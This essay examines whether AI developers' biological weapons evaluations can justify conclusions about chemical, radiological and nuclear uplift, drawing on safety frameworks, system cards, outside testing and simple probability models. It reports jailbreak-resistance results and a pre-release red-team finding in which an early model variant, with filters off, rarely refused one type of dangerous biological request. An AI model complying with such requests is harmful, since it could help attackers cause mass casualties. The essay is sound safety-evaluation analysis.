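# Whether Biological Weapons Evaluations of AI Predict Chemical and Nuclear Weapons Capability

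## The four kinds of weapon and how AI models are tested for them

Governments commonly group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models check whether it could help someone make or use one of these weapons. They test most extensively for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists the relative neglect of chemical testing among the gaps in that evidence. A developer may therefore have detailed results for biology and little for the other three, and be tempted to judge the rest by the biology results. Biology would then be a proxy domain, meaning one that the developer tests to draw conclusions about another it has not tested.

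### How each weapon causes harm

A chemical weapon injures or kills people by poisoning them. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system relies on, so signals build up and overstimulate muscles and glands. Choking agents make the lungs fill with fluid. Blister agents burn the skin, eyes and airways, and they wound many more people than they kill. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, defines them by purpose rather than by a simple list, because many of the substances have ordinary industrial uses. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), any toxic chemical or precursor (a chemical used to make another) counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has a permitted use for it. Chemicals do not reproduce, so an attacker who wants more casualties generally needs a larger quantity.

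Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. *What are Biological Weapons?*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the typical weapon as an agent plus a means of delivering it. A contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it first infects and spreads to others who were nowhere near the attack. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* overview warns that such a disease could cross borders and spread quickly around the world. Other pathogens spread little beyond the people directly exposed. Toxins, unlike pathogens, do not multiply, and international law treats them as both chemical and biological weapons. Investigators might struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak or an accident, a problem that hardly arises with a nuclear explosion.

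A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material. The usual example is the dirty bomb, which combines such material with a conventional explosive. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, the explosive would in most cases do people more harm than the radiation. The material becomes less concentrated as it spreads over a few blocks or miles, leaving contamination, fear and a potentially expensive clean-up. Hospitals and construction sites routinely use radioactive sources, but the NRC says the vast majority of the sources that it and its partner states license would be of no use in a dirty bomb.

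A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei, and in some designs also by fusion. It kills through blast, heat and radiation. The NRC puts the explosion at millions of times the power of a dirty bomb. Nobody can build one without fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at its core, and few states can make that. Enriching uranium is slow, difficult and extremely costly, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* Separating plutonium is easier but takes heavily shielded plants with remote-handling equipment. Design is a smaller obstacle than obtaining the material. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a think tank in Washington, judged that most states could design an early-generation bomb, and noted that several American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. Building a reliable weapon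 would still take a technical team with special facilities, but the Endowment called fissile material the major technical barrier. Terrorist groups face the same barrier because they would have to produce or steal the material, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

### The threat chain

An attack with any of these weapons takes a sequence of steps, which analysts call a threat chain. Broadly, the attacker chooses a weapon and a target, acquires materials, equipment and perhaps helpers, produces the agent, prepares it for delivery and delivers it, while avoiding arrest and the weapon's own effects. Analysts divide the sequence differently. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the biological version into ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification, where amplification covers anything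 that worsens the attack's effects on society.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, sets out a chain of steps for each of the four weapon types. The chemical and biological chains have the same headings. The radiological chain leaves out weaponisation, the step that prepares an agent for a delivery device. The nuclear chain goes from acquiring resources to transporting them and crossing an international border, with no production or deployment step. Defined this way, help with the nuclear chain is closer to help with smuggling than to help with building a bomb, and a comparison with biology has to allow for that.

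The same heading can cover very different work. Acquisition, for example, means obtaining controlled precursors for a chemical weapon, a living pathogen for a biological weapon and fissile material for a nuclear weapon. The step at which most attempts fail, the bottleneck, matters most because help with other steps doesn't remove it. Expert advice on bomb design does little for a group that has no fissile material.

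### Uplift and capability thresholds

Libraries and search engines already contain much dangerous information, so finding some in a model is not very informative. Developers ask instead about uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with other available tools. Gupta and colleagues define it as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, compared with using public tools alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers who study human performance use the term more broadly, for any measurable gain from AI, harmful or not.

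Uplift is a difference, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the model, and developers have picked different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collected its members' policies as of May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. A fixed year keeps the baseline from rising as ordinary tools improve, while a current baseline is closer to what an attacker could do without the model. Uplift also depends on the user, since a model that teaches a novice a great deal may offer little to someone with a doctorate.

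A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Most of the biological thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's collection depended, in some form, on whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. The policies leave "significantly" to the developer's judgement. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough for a novice, who would still have practical needs such as a laboratory and dangerous materials.

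Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Both thresholds cover chemistry and biology together.

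### Kinds of test

Knowledge tests are the cheapest to run. The model answers a set of questions on its own, and testers count the correct answers. Some tests are multiple-choice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes two harder, private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. Human experts scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, so raw scores from the two are not directly comparable, and the Institute reports each model's results relative to the experts'.

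Troubleshooting tasks come closer to what a beginner in a laboratory would want from an adviser. For *LABBench2* (2026), a collection of tests for AI in biological research, experts planted an error in a laboratory protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would make the experiment clearly fail. The model then had to name the one error that explained the failure. A harmless question on this pattern might go: a recipe for growing baker's yeast says to keep the flask at 70 °C overnight, and by morning nothing has grown; which instruction is to blame? (The temperature, because that much heat kills yeast.)

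It is unclear how much a good score on such questions means. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined an earlier version of this test and doubted that planted errors resemble the ones people really make. They also noted that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They put more trust in the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions concern practical laboratory problems and are meant to have no answer online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. The test measures some tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into written instructions, but its written questions do not measure the part that is manual skill.

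In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might, follow up on its answers and try to get past its safeguards. They can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. Gupta and colleagues accept red-teaming as a way to show that a dangerous capability exists, but not as a stable basis for deciding whether non-experts in general do better with the model than without it, which requires a comparison group.

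In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants a model and others only a search engine or similar tools, usually at random, and compare how they do. In some trials the participants write plans, which experts grade; in others they work at a laboratory bench. Having volunteers work on real weapons could break national security law or the weapons treaties, so researchers often use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "benign proxy tasks", such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. A biology trial of this kind already requires an inference from the harmless task to the weapon, and applying the result to chemical weapons requires a second. Ho and Berg point out that a trial may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the laboratory comes ready equipped, and may understate it because real attackers could have more time and determination than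 volunteers.

To base a decision on any of these results, a developer needs to say beforehand what score would justify concluding that the model lacks a capability (ruling it out) or has it (ruling it in). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that skill, and the model would need further testing. Easy tests are therefore useful mainly for ruling a capability out, which has become awkward for developers because the leading models now match or beat experts on many of the written tests.

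### Three claims that a biology result might support

Suppose a model does very well in biology and a developer concludes that it is dangerous for CBRN weapons in general. That conclusion combines three claims. The first is that a model that is good at biology is also good at chemistry or nuclear science. The second is that a model that helps people with biological weapons helps them equally with the others. The third is that the expected harm from that help is similar for every kind of weapon.

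Some notation makes the gaps between them visible. For a weapon type $d$, let $s_d$ be the model's score on tests in the relevant science, and let $p_d$ be the chance that a person who attempts the weapon succeeds. Then the uplift $u_d$ and the added danger $D_d$ are roughly

$$u_d = p_d(\text{with the model}) - p_d(\text{with public tools}), \qquad D_d = n_d \times u_d \times h_d$$

where $n_d$ is the number of people who try and $h_d$ is the harm that a success does. (This is a simplification, since a model might also tempt more people to try, or make a successful attack worse.) The claim about the model concerns only $s_d$, which appears in neither formula.

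Evidence of what a model can do therefore may not show how much it helps people. Imagine a planning exercise in which 10% of participants succeed at the biology task and 50% at the chemistry task when they use a search engine, and 60% succeed at each when they use the model. The model is equally capable in both subjects, but its uplift is 50 percentage points in biology and only 10 in chemistry, because half the participants could already do the chemistry task with a search engine. Similarly, a model with an excellent command of physics could provide almost no nuclear uplift to a group without fissile material.

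Equal uplift would not settle the claim about danger either. A ten-point increase in success with a dirty bomb is a very different concern from the same increase with a contagious pathogen, because $h_d$ differs so much and $n_d$ may differ too. A weak biology result also does not make the other weapons safe to ignore, because a model that is too poor to help with a difficult virology procedure might still help an attacker whose obstacle with another weapon is a lack of ordinary technical advice.

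## How developers use biology results to judge other weapons

OpenAI uses biology tests to judge chemical capability as well, and explains why in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. The first version, a 2023 beta, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), puts biology and chemistry in one "tracked category", which OpenAI tests before each major release and for which it prepares safeguards. It moves nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", where OpenAI studies the threat but sets no capability threshold.

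### The footnote on biology tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing harm, and the harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it as easily with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.

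The joint category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The Critical definition is almost entirely about biology. OpenAI's only example of a highly dangerous new threat is a biological agent, and the condition about working without human intervention covers only biological threats.

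In a footnote to its biological and chemical category, OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of threat. It says it will prioritize biological evaluations and use them as indicators of High and Critical capability for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. OpenAI thus gives the same reason for testing biology first and for treating the results as evidence about chemistry.

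The second decision matters because of how OpenAI turns scores into ratings. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and fixes in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. If the model falls short, the Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The Group weighs all the evidence it has and can ask for more, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. But the footnote doesn't require a chemical test, so the Group could clear a model for chemistry because it scored low on biology.

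OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its tracked categories because much of the necessary expertise is classified, the physical barriers are high, and the company cannot study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It removed radiological weapons too. OpenAI prioritizes nuclear risks because it expects them to be substantially more severe, and it says its nuclear work also informs its work on radiological weapons, which it calls "related but distinct". This seems to repeat the approach in the biology footnote, with nuclear weapons as the proxy. The match is arguably worse here, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which a dirty bomb does not need.

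OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, is more guarded. OpenAI repeats that it tests biology first because biological threats could be more severe, but leaves out the sentence about indicators. The document has three risk tiers for CBRN, and the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI also accepts that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot confirm it, and reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. If this rule were applied strictly to chemistry, a developer with no chemical results would have to treat its model as over the threshold, unless it had good grounds for thinking that a low biology score also rules out chemical capability.

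### OpenAI's system cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's cards follow the footnote closely. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the product as High in the joint biological and chemical domain. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but was acting as a precaution. It described that ability as its threshold for High capability, although the threshold in the framework also covers chemical threats. The stronger safeguards applied to chemistry too, even though OpenAI's stated reasoning mentioned only biology.

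OpenAI has since given the joint High rating to a series of models, including all three in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and, later, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of GPT-6 Astra that share its system card. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), the chapter on biological and chemical capabilities has three parts: tests for High biological capabilities, tests for Critical biological capabilities, and additional assessments. None of the parts has chemistry in its title.

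Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights some of the newer tests. In one, the model had to predict whether an experiment would support a biological hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A third asked for new computational methods for several kinds of problem, one of which, predicting molecular properties, is close to chemistry. OpenAI calls that test exploratory, and it has little obvious connection with making a known chemical weapon.

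The pattern is easiest to see in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which describes a model for life-sciences research. It lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Two cover laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, one covers knowledge relevant to biological risk, and one covers virology. In the other four, the model must predict how proteins, viruses and other biological systems behave. Some questions may well involve chemistry, as much laboratory biology does, but none of the eight tests has chemistry in its title. OpenAI did assess the model's medicinal chemistry, the design of molecules for use as drugs, but lists that work under beneficial capabilities. The company evidently has people who can write chemistry tests, but it has not included such tests in the weapons assessment.

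Tests of safeguards also focus more on biology than on chemistry. In the GPT-6 card, OpenAI handles misuse of biology and chemistry together, and an account that passes a "biological/chemical" risk threshold can face closer review, restrictions or a ban. But its description of safeguard testing refers to cyber and biological safeguards. Its published results on jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to abandon its safety rules) include two categories for biology, two for violence and one for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra withstood 97.3% and 98.2% of the attacks in the two biology categories, compared with 5.8% and 10.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't show whether resistance to chemical requests improved as much, unless the biology categories contain chemical prompts that their labels don't mention.

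Outside testers have also concentrated on biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes a flaw found before release. With the outer filters off, an early variant of the model rarely refused one type of dangerous biological request that earlier models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The flaw was specific to one kind of task, and SecureBio found it because it had a test for that task. A similar gap in chemistry could last longer if nobody is running the equivalent test.

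OpenAI may change its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, the GPT-6.2 card still had the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework. Cybersecurity seems to be driving the revision, and it also dominates what OpenAI tells the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the Astra launch makes seven points about safety and mentions neither biology nor chemistry.

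### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, known as ASL-3, against CBRN weapons in general. It had not established that the model had passed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, based mainly on evidence from biology. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it ran no chemical evaluations itself and based its view of chemical risk on its view of biological risk. It relied on a US government partner for nuclear and radiological testing.

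OpenAI takes the same step from biology to chemistry in its footnote. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons, rather than attaching a single rating to all four kinds. This removes the least plausible part of the inference, from biological weapons to radiological and nuclear ones. The inference from biology to chemistry remains, because a model that passes CB-1 on biological evidence receives a rating with "chemical" in its name.

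Google DeepMind also used a single threshold for CBRN uplift in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which were among the most detailed of that spring, and treats chemical and biological testing as one subject. That suits a study of reporting standards, but a "ChemBio" result is hard to use for judging a particular model's chemical risk unless the developer also says how many of the questions were about chemistry.

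### Reflection's separate ratings

Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run), has separate policy categories for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for nuclear or radiological weapons. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the Beam model "Limited" in all four categories, meaning that the model doesn't materially help attackers over defenders, or add materially to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

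For biology, Reflection ran knowledge tests, tasks in which the model used software tools, a refusal test and a small human trial. For chemistry, it reports results from one multiple-choice test, WMDP-Chem, and mentions an outside evaluation but gives no details of it in that chapter. The table shows the knowledge tests and Beam's rank among the 13 open-weight models that Reflection compared. The human reference is a score just above a typical expert's, except in virology, where it is the experts' average.

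| Knowledge test | Beam's score | Human reference | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory knowledge) | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions without images) | 52% | 21.1% | joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (laboratory work with dangerous pathogens) | 61% | 31% | 1st |
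| WMDP-Chem (chemistry relevant to weapons) | 62.4% | none given | none given |

Beam's 62.4% in chemistry is the highest score in the table and probably the least impressive. Each of the 408 questions has four options, so guessing would score 25%, whereas most of the biology questions allow any combination of statements and give no partial credit. Chemistry scores across all the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, so Beam was near the bottom even though it came first on practical questions about dangerous pathogens. This is only weak evidence against inferring ability in one subject from results in the other, because the two tests also differ in format.

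The test format may also have lowered the chemistry scores. Reflection let each model reason at its highest effort before answering the biology tests, but on WMDP-Chem it took whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, with no written reasoning. A reasoning model would probably score higher if it could work through the problems first, as an attacker would let it do.

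The choice of questions also limits Reflection's conclusion that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of general, public science. The test's creators left out information they considered too sensitive to publish, so the test could hardly have shown anything else.

The human trial gives the biology rating only limited support. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 and 6.6, and one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the gap. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Scores that low leave little room for uplift within the sample, even though the trial had no comparison group using only a search engine. But ten people per model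 are too few to reliably detect help that reaches only a minority. If Beam enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

Even so, separate ratings let readers see how little evidence Reflection's chemical chapter contains. In a joint category, a long list of biology tests can make the chemical assessment look better supported than it is.

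### Whether greater severity justifies the inference

OpenAI's premise is sound but limited. A contagious pathogen spreads on its own, so the harm from a successful attack, $h_d$, is far larger for the worst biological attacks than for chemical ones. A developer with a fixed amount of expert time should therefore spend most of it on biology, perhaps even if chemical attacks are considerably more likely to succeed.

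Using biology tests as indicators for chemistry requires a different premise, that biology scores rise and fall with how much a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. The size of $h_d$ can justify testing biology first when time is limited, but it has no bearing on whether this premise is true.

The severity argument also depends on the developer's threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework is about harm to thousands of people, and at that level a developer could reasonably regard most chemical attacks as a secondary concern. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed a hundred people and injured few others would meet the second threshold but not the first. A lower threshold covers more chemical attacks, which weakens the case for using biology results as a proxy for chemical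 weapons capability.

Wrongly inferring a model's chemical capability from its biology results is more harmful when the developer underestimates that capability. A developer that safeguards neither subject because a model does badly in biology may release a capable chemical assistant without protection. If the model does well in biology and the developer safeguards both, the worst outcome is that some chemists get unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's recent flagship models are in this safer position because they already have the High rating. The inference could still fail at the Critical threshold, where a model might be much better at designing small molecules than at engineering viruses, or for a small or specialised model whose biology scores fall just short of High.

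### What can be said for a joint category

The best practical argument for using biology results to judge other weapons is that developers have little time for more tests. OpenAI published at least four system cards between 9 July and 17 November 2026. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A second set of tests, written and graded by chemists, would have to fit into the same three weeks or delay the launch. People who understand chemical weapons and can design a good AI test are presumably scarce, and some of what they know is classified or too sensitive to write down.

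Biology and chemistry use many of the same instruments, and both involve planning experiments, reading technical literature and working out why a procedure failed. A general-purpose model that improves at these tasks in one subject will probably improve at them in the other. Toxins belong to both fields, so any boundary between the two sets of tests would be somewhat arbitrary.

Joint safeguards also make it less important which test led to a model's High rating. OpenAI's policy calls for protection against both biological and chemical misuse once a model has that rating. A developer could defend this as a precaution that covers the whole category without waiting for proof in each part. This is probably the strongest defence of current practice for models already over the threshold. It depends on the chemical safeguards working, so developers who rely on it have more reason to test those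 safeguards with chemical requests.

### The case for separate chemical tests

Biological tests can often start from an identifiable organism or toxin, and a developer can ask what the model knows about it. A list of dangerous chemicals is a poorer starting point for a test because the danger depends heavily on how a substance is used, in what quantity and in what form. Some compounds that are manageable in a laboratory become hazardous at industrial scale. The abilities that would help an attacker are practical, such as planning a synthesis, recovering from a failed reaction or scaling up a small batch. A test made up of virology questions would cover scaling up only by accident.

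Text-only tests in biology and chemistry don't measure whether a model can help by interpreting visual evidence. Biologists often judge progress from microscope images, and chemists from a spectrum, a chromatogram or the look of a mixture. Developers can't test this skill in chemistry with biology images, so someone has to collect and grade chemical ones.

The training of the people who write the tests also affects what the tests cover. If nearly everyone working on a "chem-bio" evaluation trained in biology, the questions will tend to be about pathogens, and the chemical ones will tend to be about the chemistry of living things, even if nobody decides to neglect chemistry. The eight tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 fit this pattern, though OpenAI's stated priority for biology would explain them equally well.

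Advocates of separate chemical testing can accept that no chemical attack could match a pandemic, which is the usual justification for neglecting chemical tests in favour of biology. Their argument requires only that chemical attacks are bad enough to be worth measuring, and that biology tests might miss a model's ability to assist with them. A developer that accepts this could still spend most of its budget on biology and set aside a small part for a chemical check. The UK AI Security Institute's private chemistry questions show that such a check is feasible.

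The usual thresholds hardly address the threat of a person who poisons a few chosen victims. Such an attack would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and even of the bar of 50 deaths. But ordinary technical difficulties may stop many would-be poisoners, and a model that gives good practical advice could remove some of those difficulties. Chemical tests could measure that ability, but the policy would not cover it unless the developer first decided that its thresholds should include harm on such a small scale.

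## Shared skills, separate bottlenecks and the logic of a proxy

Much of the work in a weapons project is similar whatever the weapon. Someone has to find and combine the relevant literature, plan a synthesis or an experiment, work out why a procedure failed, and keep the project on schedule. People usually learn these skills within one field, so an excellent virologist may be of little use to a chemist. Developers train general-purpose AI models on the literature of every field, so one model can help any user with all of these tasks.

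The best reason to expect biology results to carry over to other weapons is that troubleshooting takes similar reasoning in different fields. Suppose one hobbyist's bread won't rise and another's copper sulphate crystals won't form. Each needs a list of likely causes and an easy way to check them. The facts differ, but the reasoning is much the same, so a model that knows both subjects can help both people. If a biology test mainly measures this kind of reasoning, the score is also evidence about the model's ability in chemistry and nuclear engineering.

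Research on human abilities gives the argument some support. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups narrow tasks into broad abilities such as reasoning. In people, these broad abilities tend to correlate, and most psychologists accept a model with a single general factor above them. If AI models also had a strong general factor, a test in one science would partly measure ability in the others. But Freiesleben warns that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model than in people.

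### Stewart's five pathways

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, set out what AI help with a weapon might consist of. Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, listed five pathways:

- brainstorming a production process, by dividing it into steps and listing what each one needs
- giving technical assistance, where the user describes a problem or uploads an image or log file and the model diagnoses it
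- writing code to evaluate a design or simulate a step
- designing parts
- sending designs to a manufacturing service

Some of Stewart's judgements about what models could do are now out of date. In early 2024, for instance, he thought they could not produce working engineering designs. His list of pathways is still useful, and it fits the shared-skills argument well because none of the pathways is specific to one type of weapon.

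Stewart, however, thought the production processes for different weapons varied too much for a single framework to capture every use of a model, and he asked for later work to examine each weapon type separately. Nuclear production alone runs from mining and enriching uranium to operating reactors and manufacturing the weapon, and he called each step "unique". A model's skill at diagnosing faults could be useful at each step, but only when combined with knowledge of the relevant engineering.

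Each pathway also matters more for some weapons than for others. Stewart expected code and simulation to be one of the main ways a model could help, because reactor design and missile development depend on computer modelling. A biology test about failed laboratory procedures measures technical assistance but captures little about simulation. A model that is much better at engineering code than at virology could therefore help more with nuclear weapons than a developer would expect from its biology score.

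Two of Stewart's questions bear directly on uplift. The first is whether a model plays a new role or merely repackages what is already online. He thought brainstorming added little because it was repackaging. The second, which he left open, is whether a model can hold and pass on tacit knowledge. The answer could differ by field, since keeping a culture alive, running a difficult reaction and machining a metal part take different kinds of practice. A model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may pass on some of what an experienced scientist would notice, but the user still has to do the work by hand.

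### What advice cannot supply

The table goes through the threat chain in general terms and gives the main requirement at each stage.

| Stage | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and planning | Reading and reasoning | Reading and reasoning | Reading and reasoning |
| Acquisition | A living pathogen or a source of toxin | Precursors, some under legal control | Fissile material, which few states can make |
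| Production | A laboratory and practice with living material | Equipment, practice in synthesis and enough material for the intended harm | Industrial plant to make the fissile material, then a specialist team to build the weapon |
| Delivery | Keeping the agent potent and spreading it | Spreading enough of the agent | Moving the weapon and making it work |

Planning is the only stage that depends mainly on the shared skills for all three weapons, though advice can help at the others. In biology and chemistry, it could be important during production, when a beginner is likely to make mistakes and need them explained. The two fields share many laboratory methods, so there is some basis for inferring from one to the other at this stage. The inference is weaker for acquisition, because the materials and the controls on them differ. Inferences from either field to nuclear weapons are much weaker,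 because advice helps most with design, while the main obstacle is fissile material.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pictures an actor's ability to cause harm in terms of a ladder and a gate. The ladder is made of the actor's resources and expertise, and AI can add missing rungs by explaining, planning and troubleshooting. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. Its height represents only how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe the harm would be.

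Nuclear uplift can't be a single number because it depends on what the user already has. A state with nuclear scientists and a civil nuclear industry already has most of what it needs to build a weapon. The CSIS essay cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower technical and tacit-knowledge barriers for such states. The same model might therefore be useful to a government but offer almost nothing to a terrorist group. A biology trial with novices cannot reveal how much a model would help the government, because its participants start with so little of the necessary expertise and infrastructure.

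Physical barriers can also weaken without any improvement in the model. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security still considered laboratory access a hurdle, but warned that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could help someone develop weapon components unnoticed. If laboratory access became easier, a model's advice on biology and chemistry would become more dangerous, but a would-be nuclear attacker would still need fissile material.

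### Two models with invented numbers

An equal improvement in a shared skill can have very unequal results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let $q$ be the chance that a person completes a step that two weapons share, such as producing a workable plan, and let $r$ be the chance of completing everything else. Suppose AI raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6 for both weapons. For weapon A, the other steps are moderately hard, with $r = 0.25$. For weapon B, they are close to impossible, with $r = 0.001$, perhaps because an essential material is hard to get.

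In the multiplying model, a person has to pass every step, so the chance of success is

$$p = q \times r.$$

In the weakest-step model, only the hardest step matters:

$$p = \min(q, r),$$

where $r$ now stands for the hardest of the other steps.

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying model, without AI | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplying model, with AI | 0.15 | 0.0006 |
| Weakest-step model, without AI | 0.2 | 0.001 |
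| Weakest-step model, with AI | 0.25 | 0.001 |

If the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, AI makes success three times as likely for both weapons. In 10,000 attempts with each, that adds 1,000 successes for weapon A but only four for weapon B. If the overall chance instead equals the chance of completing the weakest step, it rises by a quarter for weapon A and does not change for weapon B, whose weakest step is not the shared one.

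Relative uplift can therefore transfer from one domain to another even though absolute risk does not. A developer that found threefold uplift in biology might reasonably guess that uplift is also threefold in another domain, at least if the probabilities of completing each step multiply. But it still wouldn't know how likely an attack in that domain was without AI, so it couldn't estimate how many more would succeed with AI.

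Even the relative increase transfers between domains only if AI improves the same steps by the same factor. If building one weapon involves two steps and AI makes success at each three times as likely, the overall chance of success rises ninefold. If people in one domain already pass the shared step half the time, AI can at most double their success rate at that step.

Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether attackers can try again. The multiplying model suits someone who gets one chance at each step. Someone with time and money could repeat a failed step, unless the failure killed them or attracted attention. With ten independent tries at the shared step, a person would pass it 89% of the time without AI ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) and almost always with it. If the other steps still allow only one try, the chance of success with weapon A rises from about 0.22 without AI to 0.25 with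 it. That is close to the weakest-step result, so an attacker who can retry the shared step may gain much less from AI than one who cannot.

Weapon B still deserves attention despite its small absolute increase, because a success with it might do far more harm. AI adds 250 times as much to the chance of success with weapon A as with weapon B. If equally many people tried each, weapon B would account for more of the added danger when one success with it did more than 250 times as much harm as one with weapon A.

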